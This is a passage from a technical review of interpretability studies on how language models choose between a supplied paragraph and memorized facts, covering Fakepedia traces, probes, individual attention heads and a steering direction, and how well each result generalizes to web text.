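The traces may help to predict whether a model followed the paragraph, even if they don't explain why. Monea and colleagues collected 4,000 answers from GPT2-XL, half of them grounded. They described each answer by 18 MGCT effects, one for each combination of six token groups and three types of state. They then trained XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, on 80 percent of the answers and tested it on the rest. They chose GPT2-XL because its traces differed least between grounded and ungrounded answers, which should make its answers the hardest to classify.

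The classifier was right 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 76.3 percent for one that used only the model's output probabilities. With 800 test answers, chance variation for the better classifier is about two points either way, too little to explain the gap. The most important of the 18 features accounted for 23.4 percent of the total importance, so the classifier relied on a combination of features rather than a single position.

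The result covers one model and one dataset, and Monea and colleagues report no test on relations missing from the training data. The collection has four false facts derived from each true one, so paragraphs about the same subject could appear in both the training and test sets. Half the answers in the test set were ungrounded. If only one in ten were ungrounded and the error rate stayed the same for both grounded and ungrounded answers, about 40 percent of the classifier's warnings would be false alarms.

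The method would be awkward to use outside research. It requires identifying the tokens that name the subject, which is easy with a template but not with a free-form question. It also needs many extra runs for each answer. With 12 token positions and three types of state, it needs 36 restored runs in addition to the clean and corrupted ones.

Checking whether an answer is the false object in the Fakepedia paragraph also tells the two kinds of answer apart, and it takes much less computation. The researchers used this check to label the answers. A classifier based on internal states would be more useful when the text and the model's memory agree, but this one was never given such cases.

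### Detectors that read the states directly

Most later detectors skip the interventions and need only the run that produces the answer. They use a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal states as input. Tighidet and colleagues trained linear probes and tested them on groups of relations left out of training. They also kept similar subjects and objects from appearing in both the training and test sets. The best accuracy was 87 percent, for the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, where guessing would give 50 percent. A probe on the first token of the prompt, which comes before any false statement, did no better than guessing. The 87 percent is not directly comparable with the Fakepedia study's 92.8 percent, because the models and prompts differ, but it comes from a stricter test. Accuracy also varied with the choice of examples for the balanced dataset, sometimes with a standard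 deviation of up to 11 points.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, removed the conflict from the training data. They took passages from Wikipedia and checked whether a model could name a particular person, place or thing without seeing the passage. They deleted the name from the passage if the model could, so that it had to remember the name, and otherwise left it in for the model to read. This gave them 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. No article appeared in both training and test data.

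Their linear probe combined the states from all layers. At the first token of the answer, it scored 0.91 to 0.92 on macro-F1, a measure that weighs both classes equally and has a maximum of 1. At the last token of the name, it reached 0.96 for one model. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording was enough to classify some of the answers correctly, but far from all.

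The probe did less well on conflicts, the case that Fakepedia is about, scoring 0.77 to 0.81 on ParaRel prompts with a false statement. It still beat the probes of Tighidet and colleagues, which were built for conflicts but scored 0.64 to 0.76 on the same prompts. Brink and colleagues conclude that training without conflicts is better, since a probe trained on conflicts may learn how a model resolves them instead of where the answer comes from. Surface cues also affect their own probe, whose score fell to 0.72 when they put the right answer into an unrelated passage.

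Other detectors use similar signals to find hallucinations. In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a small model, Qwen3-0.6b, drew on the supplied documents and how much its MLPs added from memory. They found that hallucinations arose when MLPs in the later layers added too much. This supports the link between MLPs and ungrounded answers, but these layers are later than the ones Meng and colleagues identified for recall. MGCT restores all layers together, so it cannot show which layers are responsible. Tan and colleagues also applied their classifiers to answers from GPT-4.1-mini, using the small model as a proxy. This can help catch errors, but it does not show how GPT-4.1-mini arrived at its answers.

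*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that simple linear probes often matched or beat the more complex detectors it tested, and that detectors trained on one question set worked poorly even on similar ones. Monea and colleagues compared their classifier only with output probabilities, so it remains unclear whether their compute-intensive traces contain anything that a linear probe could not detect in a single run of the model.

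Another baseline is to read the answer itself. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that, when models generated text in the usual way, ten simple features of the visible answer matched or beat probes on internal states at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. It did not test whether either method could identify an answer's source, and the results there may differ. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) suggests that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, which can include associations that lead to a false answer. A probe may therefore be better at identifying an answer that came from memory than at telling whether that answer is correct.

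## Is grounding spread through the model or controlled in one place?

In *A Glitch in the Matrix*, Monea and colleagues concluded that grounding is "a distributed process", unlike the recall of facts. Other researchers have switched models between answering from memory and answering from the text by changing one attention head or one direction in the residual stream. The experiments measured different things, so these results don't necessarily contradict each other.

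### The argument for a distributed process

The argument is based on the traces, in which no component stood out for grounded answers as the MLPs did for answers from memory. When presenting the traces, Monea and colleagues write only that grounding "may be a more distributed process", but in the introduction and discussion they state as a finding that grounding is distributed.

A computation can be spread over token positions, layers, or the attention heads within a layer. MGCT restores all layers at one position together, so it can only detect a spread over positions. For example, if a single attention head at the last token copied "Nintendo" from the paragraph, the trace would show the same effect of attention there as if hundreds of heads had each contributed a little. The original LLaMA is also a problem for the argument, because its effects were spread out for answers from memory too.

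Repetition could also hide a strong component, because a Fakepedia paragraph usually names its subject and the false object more than once. Monea and colleagues don't say whether they masked the subject only in the question or in the paragraph too. They sorted the tokens into one subject and the text after it, which suggests that they masked it only in the question. In that case, the model could still take "Nintendo" from the paragraph, and the lack of a dominant component might only mean that the subject's name in the question hardly mattered.

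The trace also starts at the first masked token. If that token is in the question, none of the restored states belong to the paragraph, where the model has to find the grounded answer. Masking the subject in the paragraph as well would extend the trace to the paragraph, but the model could still copy the word "Nintendo" from it.

### One attention head and the capital of Poland

Yu and colleagues also used their world capitals prompts, such as the one that calls London the capital of Poland, to look for individual heads. The residual stream is a sum, so they could calculate how much each head's contribution raises the logits of "Warsaw" and "London". They did this for all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b on 200 prompts, half of which the model had answered from memory. One head in layer 15 consistently favored the memorized capital, and one in layer 19 favored the city in the prompt.

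They then multiplied a head's value vectors, which determine what the head passes on, by a constant while the model was running. Using a factor of −0.7 for the layer 15 head raised the share of answers that named the city in the prompt from 26 to 86.2 percent over the full set of prompts (the abstract gives 88 percent) and reduced the share of memorized answers from 43 to 4 percent.

This is a large effect for one head, but that head is involved in recall. A negative factor makes it suppress "Warsaw", which removes the main competitor to "London". When Yu and colleagues instead strengthened the layer 19 head, answers from the prompt increased by only 12 points. One head can therefore determine which answer the model gives even if many others are involved in reading the prompt, so the result doesn't refute the claim that grounding is distributed.

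The layer 15 head also has a narrow range, since the words its weights promote most strongly are largely geographical. The same scaling failed on CounterFact, a collection of facts about many subjects, where both the true and the false answers became rarer and other answers more common. Fakepedia covers 23 relations, including who developed a product, so a head for geography is unlikely to determine the model's answers to most of its items.

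### Heads that suppress copying

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used 10,000 prompts based on CounterFact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small completed 96 percent of them with the false word. Four attention heads in the later layers strongly promoted that word. Two others, in the last two layers, accounted for about 70 percent of its suppression.

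These two heads attended to "Google" in the prompt and lowered its logit, rather than looking up "Apple". When the researchers multiplied these heads' attention from the last token to the false word by five, the share of true answers rose from 4 to 50 percent. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30 to 50 percent.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, reproduced most of these results and then tested whether the heads respond specifically to false statements. They put the true fact into the prompt instead of a false one, so the model only had to repeat it. Strengthening the heads by a factor of five lowered GPT-2's accuracy to below 90 percent, and a factor of ten lowered it to below 70 percent. This should not happen if the heads respond only to false statements. The heads seem to suppress copying in general, which favors the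 true answer only when the word available for copying is false.

Campregher and colleagues also noticed that the subject's name contained the true answer in 62.3 percent of the GPT-2 prompts. With a factor of ten, the model gave the true answer in 71 percent of these cases but only 23 percent of the others. Much of the apparent recall may therefore have been copying from another part of the prompt.

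A head's role can also depend on the topic. In Pythia-6.9B, one head favored the word in the prompt when the answer was a place and the remembered word when it was a language. Its average contribution across the dataset was close to zero, so a search based on averages would miss it. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) reports that Li, Chen and Tong found in 2025 that heads favoring context and heads favoring memory can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and that the effects of several interventions do not always add up.

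It is therefore unlikely that the same attention head controls whether the model answers from the text or from memory across prompts. But the choice could still depend on only a few heads for any given prompt, and those heads could vary from prompt to prompt.

Fouilhé and colleagues reran the world capitals experiment on 31 models, without changing any heads, and found that the answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. After a false statement about a capital, Qwen3-14B gave the memorized answer 0 percent of the time in the original question-and-answer format, but 95 percent of the time when the question was replaced by an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". So even when a study finds the heads responsible for a model's choice under one wording, the model may make the opposite choice under another.

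They also translated the residual stream after each layer into word probabilities. In every model family, a clear preference for one answer appeared only in the second half of the network. But the model may have selected a source earlier, since this method detects a preference only once it is expressed as answer words.

### One direction for choosing the source

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024), Minder, Du and colleagues, including Monea and West, looked for a switch between context and memory that would work across topics. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. The researchers added an instruction to each Fakepedia item, telling the model either to use only the context or to ignore it. For the paragraph on iOS 8, the right answer is "Nintendo" when the model is told to use the context and "Apple" when it is told to ignore it.

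They scored the models by pair accuracy, which counts an item as correct only if the model gives the right answer under both instructions. A model that always repeats the paragraph scores zero, and so does one that always answers from memory. This makes pair accuracy a better test than the original Fakepedia score of whether a model can switch sources when instructed.

Minder and colleagues trained the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 of these examples. To find where the model processes the instruction, they ran it on two prompts that differed only in the instruction, and replaced the attention outputs at the last token of one run with those from the other. Replacing them in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer from context to memory, or from memory to context. These layers seem to carry the choice of source rather than the answer itself, since the answer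 from the context remained improbable until after layer 24.

The researchers traced the answers using more pairs of prompts, which had the same instruction but different answers. The remembered answer and the answer from the context entered the last position at different layers, although layer 24 was important for both. More than one set of layers could bring in the answer from the context, which suggests some redundancy.

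Next, they looked for the choice in the residual stream at the last token after layer 16. If h is this vector and u is a direction of length 1, the product u·h measures how far h extends along u. The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and trained u so that exchanging only this component between two prompts with opposite instructions would also exchange their answers. They could then remove the written instruction and set the component by hand:

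h′ = h − (u·h)u + cu

The first two terms remove h's existing component along u, and the last term adds a chosen amount, set by c. The researchers used c = 6 to make the model follow the context and c = −6 to make it answer from memory.

With this single change, the trained model reached a pair accuracy of 83 percent, compared with 95 percent when it had the written instruction. The same direction gave 73 percent in the ordinary instruction-following model, which had not been trained on the task and did far worse with written instructions. In the base model, which had no instruction training, it gave above 83 percent when the prompt contained ten worked examples and 0 percent when it contained none. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B.

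The direction also works in versions of Llama that never had the extra training, so that training can't have created it. The models also appear to use the direction themselves, since the versions and prompt formats that did better on the task also separated the two instructions more clearly along it, with a correlation of 0.908.

All of those measurements used prompts with an instruction about which source to use. Half of the original Fakepedia benchmark used prompts without one. Steering can override the choice a model makes without an instruction, but the model may normally make that choice through a different mechanism.

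Steering was also less effective when the model could not copy the answer from the context. In an arithmetic version of the task, models did better when the context stated the answer, such as (5 + 1)/2 = 7, than when it stated only that 5 + 1 = 8 and they had to work out that (5 + 1)/2 is now 4. Steering can make a model favor the context, but the model still has to work out what follows from it.

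### The same direction on web text

In October 2026 Dinh Ho and colleagues tested the published directions on passages that each model had resisted, meaning it had kept to its own answer after reading them. They used Fakepedia paragraphs and real web passages with one name changed. The table shows the percentage of times the models gave the passage's false answer, first with only the published prompt, which tells the model to follow the context, and then with the prompt and steering together.

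| Model | Fakepedia, prompt only | Fakepedia, with steering | Web text, prompt only | Web text, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.1 | 96.8 | 46.7 | 47.4 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 51.6 | 95.7 | 26.8 | 51.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.0 | 97.8 | 36.4 | 46.5 |

On Fakepedia, steering worked almost every time, although for Llama and Gemma the prompt alone accounted for most of this success. On web text, steering changed the outcome for Llama in only one more passage out of 152. Mistral gained 25 points, but on a set of only 56 passages.

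The web passages come from the benchmark introduced in *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The false name replaces the true one only at the first mention, so the rest of the passage may still support the true answer. A lower success rate is to be expected, because a model that rejects the false name may be relying on the rest of the passage.

But other methods did much better on the same passages. For each passage, Dinh Ho and colleagues searched for a string of 20 tokens that would make the model give the false answer when added to the end. These strings worked on 88 to 95 percent of the web passages. The comparison is somewhat unfair to steering, because each search targeted one answer to one question. A written instruction is more comparable. The best one they tried worked on 73.7 percent of the web passages for Llama, compared with 47.4 percent for steering. They picked that instruction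 after seeing the results, which inflates its score, but a gap of 26 points is hard to explain by selection alone.

The direction may therefore be specific to texts like those in Fakepedia, on which Minder and colleagues trained it. This would fit with the results of Hagström and colleagues, who compared seven methods for controlling how models use context and found that many performed better on simple artificial data than on realistic text. The re-test only covered steering towards the context, so it doesn't show whether the direction can make a model ignore a web passage.

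### Choosing a source and extracting the answer

The findings would fit together if a few places in a model determine whether it answers from the text or from memory, while many parts help extract an answer from the text. A single direction could then switch the source, but would help less when the answer requires some reasoning. A trace of grounded answers might also show no dominant component. This is an interpretation, and none of these studies tested both parts of it on the same prompts.

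The evidence that extraction is spread out is the weaker of the two. In GPT-2 small, a few attention heads strongly promoted the word from a one-sentence context. In Llama, replacing attention outputs at a single token position, in a limited set of layers, was enough to bring in a different answer from the context. A long paragraph that repeats its claim may give a model several ways to find the same answer, each sufficient alone, rather than requiring many parts of the model to contribute.

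Researchers could distinguish these cases by disabling more and more attention heads while a model reads Fakepedia paragraphs. If many heads each contribute a part, grounded answers should become steadily rarer. If several routes are each sufficient, little should change until the last one is disabled. If disabling one small set of heads removed grounded answers across all relations but left recall intact, extraction would be localized, contrary to the distributed interpretation.

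Researchers could test whether the choice of source is localized by measuring the model's activation along the direction on prompts that don't specify a source. If the model makes the choice there, the activation should predict whether the answer will be grounded, and fixing it at a neutral value should weaken the model's preference for either source. If neither happened, the direction would be a way to override a choice the model makes elsewhere.

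The weak results on web text are already some evidence against a single switch, at least for Llama. Training a direction on web passages would help explain them. If the new direction closely matched the Fakepedia one, the contradictions within the passages would probably explain the weak results. If it differed and worked much better on web text, models would have different switches for different kinds of text.
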